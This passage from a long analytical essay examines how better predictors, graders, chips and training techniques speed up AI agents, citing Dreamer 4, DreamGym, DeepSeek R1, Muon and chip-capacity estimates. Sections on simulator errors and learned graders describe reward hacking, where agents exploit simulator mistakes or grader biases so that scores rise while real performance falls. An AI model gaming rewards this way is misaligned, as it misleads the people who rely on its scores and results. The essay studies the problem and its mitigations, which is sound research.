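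The experiment also compared two predictors as starting points for agents. Hafner and colleagues built one agent from Gemma 3, the vision-language model behind π0.7, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Gemma 3 was trained with far more data and computing power than the Minecraft world model, but the agent built on the world model did better when both agents only imitated players. General prediction helped less than predicting the agent's own surroundings, at least in a game that differs so much from ordinary photographs and text. An advance in a general predictor may therefore speed up a specialised agent less than the predictor's size and cost suggest.

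Dreamer 4's training resembles the way developers apply RL to a pretrained language model. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview that now covers Dreamer 4, notes that a language model uses the same network to predict text and choose what to write, while Dreamer 4 has a separate part for choosing actions. Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently general agents learn some model of their environment anyway, and Dreamer 4's developers train that model first.

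Genie 3, also from Google DeepMind, generates photorealistic worlds that a user can move around in. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for three-dimensional games that could also follow instructions in Genie 3's worlds, and that improved there using only experience it generated itself. The developers hope this kind of practice will eventually help robots, but for now the agent has a short memory and struggles with long tasks. Hafner and colleagues could not test Genie 3 on Minecraft tasks because it accepted only camera movements and a single "interact" button. An agent could learn to navigate with such limited controls but not to handle objects.

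Text agents can practise inside a language model. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduced DreamGym, in which a model stands in for the websites and programs that an agent normally uses. When the agent clicks a button, the model reasons about what the site would do and writes the resulting page. DreamGym starts with a store of real recordings and adds new experience to it. Ordinary RL is difficult to set up on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, and DreamGym beat all the alternatives there by over 30%. Where ordinary RL was possible but expensive, DreamGym matched two standard methods using only simulated experience.

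In DreamGym, better text prediction should give the agent a more realistic simulated world to practise in, even if the developer never makes the predictor part of the agent. If a developer released a language model only to answer questions, other people could still use it to simulate a world for training agents.

### When the simulator is wrong

Trial and error in a simulator reinforces whatever works there, including anything that works only because of the simulator's mistakes. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 Minecraft tasks inside several world models. In one of them, Oasis, the player placed a few blocks and the model filled in a large structure that the player hadn't built. An agent training there could learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a wall. It would earn high rewards in training but leave the wall unfinished in the real game.

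The player completed 5 of the 16 tasks in the larger version of Oasis, none in a model called Lucid and 14 in Dreamer 4. But in Dreamer 4, items in the player's inventory sometimes changed over time. The model could also use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so anything that happened earlier could disappear when the player looked away. V-JEPA 2 had a related problem in planning, because each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate.

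Hafner and colleagues guarded against these errors in two ways. They trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play instead of concentrating on successful ones, because a model trained mostly on successes will predict success too often. They also penalised the agent for straying far from how people play. This keeps the agent in situations the world model was trained on, but makes it harder for the agent to discover a strategy that no person has tried.

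The other remedy is to keep checking against reality. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) proposes a design in which simulated experience supplements real experience. An agent keeps a new skill only if the skill passes a set of checks, which can include simulated tasks. Periodic runs in the real environment reset the pass marks, so a skill is less likely to pass because of a quirk of the simulator. The design uses simulation mainly to test skills in rare and hostile situations, which would take a long time to come up in real use.

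### Grading attempts and writing tasks

RL needs a reward for every attempt. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but nobody has written one that can reliably tell whether a report is well argued or a room is tidy. A predictor can make these judgements. Brohan and colleagues, for example, trained a smaller version of RT-2 both to move a robot and to predict from camera images whether the robot had succeeded. *NORA-1.5* (2025) used a world model to help decide which robot movements to favour in training. A grader needs no goals and takes no actions, so it can be entirely non-agentic.

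DeepSeek's R1 is a well-documented case with language models. To reward helpful answers, the company had its chatbot V3 compare pairs of answers to the same question. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled so that position would not affect the result. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a grader on them. The usual way to do this is to give each answer a score r and minimise

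−log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)),

where σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first answer is better. The grader then scores new answers during RL. V3's ability to tell good answers from bad ones thus became part of the training signal for R1.

A small improvement in a grader can matter a great deal when success is rare. Suppose an agent solves 5% of its tasks, and the grader accepts 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts about 48 correct ones and 95 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rewards go to failures. If a better grader accepts only 1% of wrong attempts, that share falls to one sixth. Improving only the grader, which is a predictor, would therefore let the agent learn much more from the same number of attempts.

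This calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are random, but they don't stay random during RL. If the grader overrates long answers or confident-sounding reports, attempts with those features earn more reward and become more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided learned graders when it trained R1-Zero to reason, because it expected the model to exploit them. For R1, it used the helpfulness grader in only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. In a run that used the grader for longer, its scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

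A weak grader limits how long developers can usefully run RL, and a stronger one raises that limit. Developers of non-agentic AI would find this spillover hard to prevent. For instance, an agent developer could use Scientist AI's estimated probability that an action will achieve the agent's goal as the reward. An honest and well-calibrated predictor would make a very good grader, although training agents against it would also favor actions whose chance of success it overestimates.

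Predictors can also supply the training tasks. R1-Zero learned nothing from a problem when its 16 attempts all failed or all succeeded. An agent that succeeds half the time will almost always produce some successes and some failures in 16 attempts. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time will produce both on only about 15% of problems, so most of the computation is wasted. DreamGym's model writes new tasks that challenge the agent at its current level and makes them harder as the agent improves. A person could do this too, but not for thousands of tasks a day.

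### How much agent data each use still needs

These systems differ enormously in how much data they need from robots, players or agents at work.

| System | What the predictor learned from | Data from acting |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | Web images and text | Demonstrations from 13 robots over 17 months |
| π0.7 | Web images, text and video | Demonstrations, failures and earlier controllers' attempts, from many kinds of robot |
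| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours from a robot arm |
| Video PreTraining | 270,000 hours of online gameplay | Up to about 2,500 hours of recorded play |
| Dreamer 4 | About 2,500 hours of gameplay | Key presses and mouse movements for the same hours |
| DreamGym | Text | A starting store of real recordings |
| R1's helpfulness grader | Text | None; V3 compared written answers |

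Dreamer 4 may need much less action data than the table suggests. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the world model on all the video but revealed the player's actions for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, the model gained 85% to 100% of the accuracy that the full set of actions provided, depending on the measure. With 10 hours, it gained 53% to 75%. It also learned to predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game where it had seen only video. However, this experiment measured how well the model predicted video. The agent that found diamonds had learned from all 2,500 hours of actions, and nobody knows how well it would have played with 100.

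Graders and text simulators need the least agent data, because the text they learn from already describes much of what they have to judge or simulate. Progress in text prediction should carry over to them almost directly. Robots need the most agent data. Meta's 62 hours of robot data were enough to move cups and boxes with help from people, whereas Physical Intelligence needed a large and varied collection to fold shirts, and Xiaomi later claimed 100,000 hours. Better predictors reduce the robot data needed for a given task, but developers have used them to attempt harder tasks, which still require a lot of robot data.

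## Chips, data centres and the cost of running models

Chatbots, robot controllers, graders and coding agents all run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Better accelerators help nearly every kind of AI, but not always equally, because pretraining, RL and everyday use put different demands on the chips.

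### Three uses of the same chips

A language model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses to process a token, or about 2N operations for N active parameters. Pretraining also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4N operations, for a total of about 6N per token. Running the model in everyday use takes about 2N operations per token. Reinforcement learning (RL) involves both running and training the model, since it first generates attempts and then learns from them.

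By this count, learning from an attempt should take three times as much compute as writing it, but in practice the writing usually takes longer. In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel. When a model writes, it must finish each token before starting the next, and the chips must read the parameters from memory again for every token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can run Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's open model with a trillion parameters. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds. A rack serving one user could therefore generate at most about 1,150 tokens a second, with most of its arithmetic units idle. If 870 users share each reading, it can generate about 670,000 tokens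 a second. Beyond 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding more no longer increases the total. These figures assume ideal conditions and questions of 8,000 tokens, and real racks are slower.

The same accelerators serve all three uses because the operations are the same, differing only in their balance between arithmetic and memory. RL can use the chips more efficiently than a chatbot does because nobody is waiting for an answer, so the developer can run very large batches of attempts.

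### Training an agent mostly means running it

A *rollout* is the stage of RL in which the model makes its attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of a training step's time. Its own smaller measurements gave 49% to 58%. Developers can't avoid this work by reusing old attempts, because each update changes the model and the next update needs attempts from the new version.

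Most of these measurements come from models that reason at length, not from agents. *SortedRL* (2026) predicts that rollouts will take a still larger share for agents, whose attempts are longer. *psRL* (2026), a paper on agent training, describes the rollout stage as standard batched inference (running a trained model). Much of the software that makes a chatbot cheaper to run can therefore also make an agent cheaper to train.

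Suppose a developer trains an agent on one million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, or 50 billion tokens in total. The attempts cost $100,000 at $2 per million tokens, but only $10,000 at $0.20. The developer can keep the $90,000 difference or spend it on nine million more attempts. If the agent solves a hard task once in a million attempts on average, one million attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success to learn from, while ten million would give about ten successes. Lower running costs can therefore partly make up for a weaker starting model.

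The saving on the whole training run is smaller, because the updates still cost as much as before. If the attempts made up 70% of the original cost and became ten times cheaper, the cost of the run would fall from about $143,000 to $53,000, a factor of 2.7.

Tenfold price cuts are realistic. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance on a test of graduate-level science questions has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about eleven months. But this is the price of answering one multiple-choice question, and it is falling partly because smaller models are improving. A developer who wants the best possible agent may spend the savings on a larger model or longer tasks, and then the cost of training doesn't fall.

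### Techniques that make running cheaper

One technique is to store and multiply numbers with less precision. Kimi's trillion parameters fill 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, compared with the 2,000 they would fill at 16 bits, so the chips read a quarter as much data for every token. The rounding can make a model slightly less accurate. Chatbots and finished agents benefit about equally, but agent training has an extra difficulty. The training update uses the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, and according to the survey of rollouts, these probabilities must match the ones the training code calculates. If the developer rounds the model for writing but not for training, the two can differ.

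Another technique reuses stored attention values. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use the earlier tokens each time they predict a new one. For each earlier token, the model uses two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The chips can keep these in memory instead of recalculating them.

Agents gain far more from this than someone who asks a chatbot a single question. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and each step adds 2,500 tokens of reasoning, commands and results. If the model had to reread the whole record at every step, it would process

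2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 525,000 tokens.

With stored values it processes each token once, or 50,000 in all, which cuts the work in this example by about 90%. The share of repeated work is similar in real agents. Inc. Russia reports that over 85% of the tokens agents process on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, are text that the model has already seen. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, notes that this kind of reuse doesn't matter in tests with a single question and answer.

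The stored values take up memory, though, and a long session needs a lot of them. Epoch AI estimated that if all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long agent sessions, they could generate 500 million, or one fortieth as many. The estimate assumes the chips process every input from scratch, so reusing stored values would narrow the gap.

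A third technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to draft the next several tokens. The large model then checks the draft in one pass and keeps the tokens consistent with its own predictions, so it can produce several tokens each time it reads its parameters. Epoch AI estimates a speedup of about three times for writing and 1.6 to 2 times overall, since drafting doesn't make processing the input any faster.

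Drafting also works in RL training. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested it in two training set-ups, where rollouts ran 1.77 and 1.54 times faster and whole training steps ran 1.41 and 1.35 times faster. The models' scores on AIME 2024 improved just as they did without drafting. The drafting model is a pure predictor that only guesses what a larger model will write. RL also offers a source of drafts that a chatbot mostly lacks. A model in training attempts the same problems repeatedly, often with similar answers, so *SRT* (2026) proposes using old attempts as drafts for new ones.

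Together, the techniques help agents somewhat more than other AI, mainly because agents reread so much. Agents can also make more use of a price cut. If the price falls tenfold, an agent's developer can buy ten times as much practice for it, while a person who asks a question still reads only one answer.

Recent chips have pushed in the same direction. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their raw speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The measure assumes requests with 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding. On this measure, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight H200s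 from the previous generation. These capacities are modelled, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half its predicted output. The same news report puts the gain from Nvidia's next generation at 2.2-fold, so agents' advantage may grow more slowly from here.

### Scarce chips now, more chips later

A laboratory can't train an agent on a chip while it is using that chip to pretrain a predictor, so a push for non-agentic AI might slow progress on agents in the short run.

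Chips are scarce enough for competition over them to matter. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Laboratories also have many competing uses for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and running its products, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on running its models in 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that most of the research share goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that companies never release. None of these figures separate pretraining from agent training,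 so it is hard to tell how directly the two compete for chips within a laboratory.

Chips move between uses and even between rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had used for its own models. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta's chips were split about evenly between advanced AI and recommenders, the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta may since have moved more of them to advanced AI. But contracts can limit these moves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company hosts a developer's model for customers, the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research.

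Any one non-agentic project would delay AI agents only slightly by using chips that agent developers could have used. Suppose a project rents the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, triple the amount a year earlier. The project would use about 0.6% of that supply, leaving everyone else with as much computing power as the world had about two days earlier. If the project took its chips from one leading agent developer, it would delay that developer more.

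Over several years the effect can reverse, because demand leads companies to build more chips. The success of ChatGPT, which had no tools at its launch in November 2022, set off a surge in investment, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that new capacity grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the total increase since the start of 2022 at a factor of 1,000. Agents now run on chips that enthusiasm for ChatGPT helped to fund. This is probably the largest spillover from non-agentic AI through hardware so far.

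Another non-agentic project would not necessarily have a comparable effect. In 2022 the chip industry could respond easily because it was already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could redirect factories to AI. By 2026 yearly investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion, and agents had become a major source of demand. On OpenRouter, agents process about five times as many tokens as people do. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chip makers therefore have strong reasons to expand with or without a new predictor project.

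Whether a predictor project mainly takes chips from agents or adds to the supply depends on how fast chip factories can expand. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to generate tokens to grow about 3.4-fold a year and demand to grow about tenfold, though it calls the estimates highly uncertain. If factories are already expanding as fast as they can, the project takes chips from other users, and some of those chips would have gone to agents. If higher prices can still lead to more factories, part of the project's budget pays for extra chips, which the owner can rent to an agent developer once the project ends. Colossus 1, for example, needed no rebuilding for a different company's models. This would create a hardware overhang, in which chips already in place let later agents improve suddenly.

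### Could hardware favour predictors?

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. For example, researchers had the basic methods for training neural networks decades before gaming GPUs made large networks practical. Hooker expected specialised chips to make such wins more common by speeding up work on established ideas and making it more expensive to try anything else. In principle, someone could exploit this effect by designing chips that run predictors well and agents badly.

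A chip specialised for one architecture would not speed up predictors without also speeding up agents. In 2024 the startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip that gains speed by running only transformers. But a transformer that estimates the probability of a flood performs the same sequence of multiplications as one that operates a web browser. RL changes the values of the parameters but not that sequence, and an agent's scaffold runs on an ordinary processor. A transformer-only chip could even put predictors at a disadvantage. If the best version of Scientist AI needed a different architecture, it would have to compete on slower hardware against agents built from transformers.

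Inference chips separate running a model from training it, but both predictors and agents go through both stages. Until 2026 Google used a single TPU design for training and running models. Quartz (2026) reports that the eighth generation has two, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference and agents. Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs* explains that training needs a great deal of arithmetic, whereas running a model for users needs fast memory and short delays. Agents probably gain more than predictors from a good inference chip, since they write and reread so much in use and their training consists largely of rollouts.

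Hardware would favour predictors over agents only if it were good at something that predictors need and agents don't, or if it lacked something that only agents need. A chip with the parameters of a protein-structure model permanently fixed in its circuits would meet the first condition, because it could only predict protein structures. An agent could still consult the chip, but nobody could turn the chip into an agent. Fixing a general language model in a chip would work less well, because anyone could still use the model as an agent by calling it in a loop, even though no one could train it further with RL.

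Memory is the most obvious thing to leave out of a chip meant for predictors rather than agents. A chip with strong arithmetic but little memory could handle pretraining and short questions reasonably well but would struggle with sessions of 262,000 tokens. This would make agents more expensive without ruling them out, since a developer could spread a session over more chips. It would also make a predictor worse at reading long documents. Customers are instead buying chips that favour agents. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB200 and GB300, supplied about 73% of the world's modelled capacity for running agents but only half of its peak arithmetic. For its next platform, Nvidia also promises a processor that speeds up agents' tool calls, which a pure predictor never makes.

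## Training techniques, data and know-how that carry over

A new training technique may help with only one kind of model or task, whereas a faster chip speeds up any network that runs on it. Still, many techniques are useful across a wide range of models and tasks. For example, DeepSeek (2026) gave its V4 language models a new attention design, a new optimiser and training on very long texts. It then trained separate versions for mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, and taught a final model to match the outputs of all of them. DeepSeek had to develop the general techniques only once for all four purposes.

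Other techniques matter mainly to agents. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents whose records keep growing, includes tools that delete old command outputs, save notes to files and report how much room is left. These tools would add little to a system that answers one question at a time.

| Direct use | Advance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any large network | Transformer | Google researchers designed it for translation in 2017, and coding agents now run on it |
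| | Optimisers | Muon came from a contest to train small text predictors, and V4 uses it |
| | FlashAttention | It calculates the same attention with less memory traffic, whatever the model is for |
| | Mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each token | V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token in every task |
| | Long context | V4 accepts a million tokens, from documents or from an agent's history |
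| Prediction | Rules for balancing model size against amount of text | Researchers fitted them to errors in next-word prediction |
| Agents | RL algorithms | They need attempts with rewards, which a pure predictor never makes |
| | Task environments | DeepSeek built a sandbox system specifically for agents |
| | Memory and tool interfaces | The tools in *LOCA-bench* manage a history of actions |
| One science | AlphaFold's use of related protein sequences | Web pages and computer screens have no equivalent |
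| | Weather models' grids of the globe | The same is true of these |

The table concerns direct use. A technique that helps only with prediction can still reach agents indirectly, because developers build agents from predictors.

### Long context

A model's context is the text it can use when it produces the next token. A long context lets a predictor compare several scientific papers at once. An agent's context holds the history of its task, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the errors it has encountered. If an early error message no longer fits, the agent may repeat the mistake that caused it.

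Long contexts take a lot of computation because a standard transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones. A text of n tokens has n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, which is about 8 million for 4,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. A text 250 times as long therefore needs about 62,500 times as many comparisons.

In some layers of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the network merges the stored values of every four tokens into one entry, and a small scoring component picks the 1,024 most relevant entries. With a million tokens, these layers read 1,024 of 250,000 entries. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all of the entries, about 7,800. Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the stored values that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

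This design works equally well for predictors and agents because a scientific paper and a log of commands are both sequences of tokens. The model also has to learn to use distant text, so DeepSeek started with sequences of 4,000 tokens and extended them in stages to a million. It deliberately collected long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. A developer building a research assistant with no tools would want the same design and nearly the same data. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model intended for agents that has a similar design, in which each token attends to only 2,048 earlier positions.

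Agents can partly manage without long contexts, though. *MiroThinker* (2025) describes a research agent that makes up to 600 tool calls within 256,000 tokens. Keeping the full history of 600 calls would leave fewer than 430 tokens per call on average, so the scaffold deletes older tool outputs and keeps the model's reasoning and actions. The developers saw no loss of performance. *ContextRender* (2026) cut the history to 6,000 tokens, which lowered cost by 10% to 32% and kept performance about the same or improved it. For tasks like these, longer contexts would speed up progress in agents less than one might expect.

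### Muon

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual one, AdamW, sets the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon works on whole matrices, which are tables of parameters. Any proposed change M to a matrix breaks down into independent directions, each with its own strength:

M = UΣVᵀ.

U and V give the directions, and Σ gives their strengths. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, training would mostly follow the first direction. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength, so training also makes progress along the weaker ones.

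*When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin et al., 2026) cites an earlier result in which the Muon optimizer matched AdamW with about 52% of the pretraining computation. An agent built on a base model pretrained with Muon benefits from this reduction in computation even if its developer switches to AdamW for the agent training.

Muon helps much less reliably with the agent training itself. Ruan and Lin's team used RL to train models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a simulated household where models are rewarded only when they complete a task. In one set-up with the smallest model, Muon raised the success rate late in training from 29% to 55%. However, Muon changed the parameters by about 3.5 times as much as AdamW did, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers made the changes equal in size. With the largest model and a different RL method, well-tuned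 AdamW did about as well as Muon. Muon's clearest benefit to agents is therefore indirect, since it makes their base models cheaper to train.

### How much of the measured progress is general

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace gains in pretraining efficiency to particular innovations. An earlier estimate put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, meaning newer methods needed 1/22,000 of the computation to reach the same performance. The researchers replaced individual components of a small transformer with older ones, and compared transformers of various sizes with LSTMs, a type of network common in language models before transformers.

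Most of the components made little difference. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the performance level tested, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the components' separate gains. Improvements overlap, so combining the gains that developers report for each one overstates progress.

Scale mattered much more. The researchers fitted the models' prediction error L with

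L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is the computation used in training, A is a constant for each type of network, and 1.9 is the error that they estimate no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times the computation therefore removes 19% of the remaining error in a transformer but only 14% in an LSTM. To match a transformer at an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the computation, and at a harder target it needed 29 times. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

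| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The gains multiply to a total of about 3,360-fold, so each gain's share is calculated from logarithms. A 352-fold gain accounts for 72% of the total because log 352 is 72% of log 3,360. The transformer and the other changes are useful in almost any large network, so general techniques account for about 84% of the progress that the researchers could trace. The remaining 16% comes from a rule about pretraining, which also benefits agents when their base models follow it.

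The 84% figure covers only pretraining up to 2023, so it doesn't show that 84% of all AI progress is general. It leaves out RL, scaffolds and instruction tuning, and a technique that helps only agents would not count, however useful it was. It also misses the later change to reasoning models, which Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate for, equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. FlashAttention is excluded too, because it saves time rather than operations.

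The numbers are also uncertain because the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain that ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the less sensitive of two calculation methods. The transformer and the better balance of model size and training text still account for most of the gain across that range.

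If the largest gains depend on scale, small experiments are a poor guide to how much a technique will help agents. A research group might publish a new architecture that saves little computation in its own small predictor, and a company with a thousand times the budget might then find that the architecture makes agents far cheaper to train. Anyone who wanted to publish only techniques with little value for agents would have trouble identifying them in advance.

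The study also included no experiments with data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven model designs and seven collections of text, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. This is compatible with the result for transformers, because the transformer was already standard in 2019. Patel and Han scored models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, and they expect different text to work best for tests of coding or problem-solving. Better data may therefore carry over to agents less completely than a better architecture.

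### Human text as a record of action

Much human writing describes what people do. A repair manual contains a plan, and a thread on a computer forum may contain a command that failed, the error message and the command that worked. Programmers leave even fuller records in GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A pull request often includes a link to the bug report that prompted it, comments from reviewers and a series of corrections. A model that learns to predict these records learns a good deal about fixing bugs, although programmers didn't write them to train agents.

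*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that RL's recent success with language models is partly due to data, because better pretrained models can earn the first rewards.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) points out, however, that a pull request shows which files changed but not how the programmer found them, what else they read or how failed tests altered their approach. Its developers rearranged the contents of millions of pull requests to follow the order in which an agent would work, from the problem to the relevant files to the edits, and used a language model to rewrite uninformative notes such as "fix" as explanations. This produced 68.6 billion tokens. They also recorded agents running real tests and reading real error messages, which produced only 3.1 billion.

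In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) tested how much it helps to include agents' recorded attempts in a base model's training. They gave the model 100 billion tokens of extra training, once with these records in the mixture and once without. Most of the mixture was programmers' work, such as pull requests, whole programs and logs. They then trained both versions and the original model on the same examples of agent work. The figures are percentages of tasks solved. Terminal-Bench tests work at a command line.

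| Extra training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without agent records | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With agent records | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

Without agent records, the extra training added less than one point on SWE-bench Verified, and including them added three more. The original model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, and it scored 59.7% after the shared agent training alone. The experiment therefore measures only what more human records add at that stage, which is much less than what human text contributed in total.

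Developers who build only predictors have little reason to produce agent records, so agent developers have to make most of them. Nvidia's collection contained over a million recorded attempts with 30 million tool calls, and it covered more than ten scaffolds because records from one scaffold transfer poorly to others. Agent developers also need tasks and graders, which other models can help make. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on fewer tokens than its predecessor but on much more agentic and programming data, and the new model scored over 30 points higher on some tests. The company also changed the architecture, so the data may explain only part of the gain.

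Many programmers work in public and in writing, leaving a record that nurses and site managers don't. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that agents will need millions of recorded attempts for every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author doubts that this would stop AI progress from accelerating. If the objection is right, though, better text predictors will speed up agents less in most jobs than in programming.

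### Know-how in code and people

Large training runs fail in ways that small tests don't reveal. While DeepSeek was training V4, the model's prediction error repeatedly jumped, and returning to an earlier saved copy helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and found two remedies. The first was to choose those parts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. This slowed training by about 20%, so the software used this method only for a while after each jump. The second was to cap certain values at 10, a technique for which DeepSeek cites a 2025 OpenAI publication.

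DeepSeek published both remedies, though it admits that it doesn't fully understand why they work. Another developer can now try them on a predictor or an agent without diagnosing the problem again.

The Muon optimizer spread in a similar way. It came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so it was first used purely for prediction. The PyTorch project, which makes a widely used library for training neural networks, lists Moonshot's tool-using Kimi K2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models that used Muon or a variant of it.

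Training software carries over too. The ALFWorld experiments used an agentic extension of veRL, an open library for RL with language models. The agents ran on vLLM, which other developers had written to serve language models to many users at once. The researchers could therefore study agents without first writing a training system.

Staff who change companies take unwritten know-how with them. In July 2025 Meta named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, as chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Such a hire can bring experience gained on chatbots to a rival, but we can't tell from the appointment how much it sped up Meta's work on agents. Secrecy slows the spread of know-how. Singhal and colleagues note that most leading coding models now have a training stage like the one they tested, but that companies rarely explain how they build the data for it.

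### AlphaFold and weather models

Some non-agentic systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, have contributed very little to agents because they learn nothing about plans, commands or computer screens. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It relies on related proteins from other species, because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. GraphCast, a weather model from 2023, predicts the weather six hours ahead and feeds its prediction back in, so 40 steps give a ten-day forecast.

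A research agent can use either system as a tool, which helps with biology or weather but not with agent work in general. AlphaFold uses attention, a technique from language research. None of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and none of the main new components of V4, came from protein or weather prediction. There may be smaller contributions from those fields, but a large one would probably have appeared among these innovations or components. AlphaFold's success may also have brought DeepMind money and staff that later helped its agents, but that effect would be very hard to measure.

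A project with a narrow purpose can still have large spillovers. The transformer was developed for translation, but it accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues traced. It spread because it could process almost any sequence, whereas AlphaFold's most distinctive parts suit only proteins and similar molecules.

### From agents to predictors

Techniques also carry over from agents to non-agentic AI. In 2017 OpenAI introduced an RL method called proximal policy optimisation and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Five years later the company used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to give answers that people preferred. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a variant of the method that removes the second network, which the original used to estimate expected reward.

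Training on agent data can also improve non-agentic abilities. daVinci-Dev trained models to fix bugs as agents, and the models also improved on tests of general programming and scientific knowledge. A company that wants a better question-answering system may therefore have a reason to collect agent data, even if it doesn't plan to sell an agent.

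## Why developers turn tools into agents

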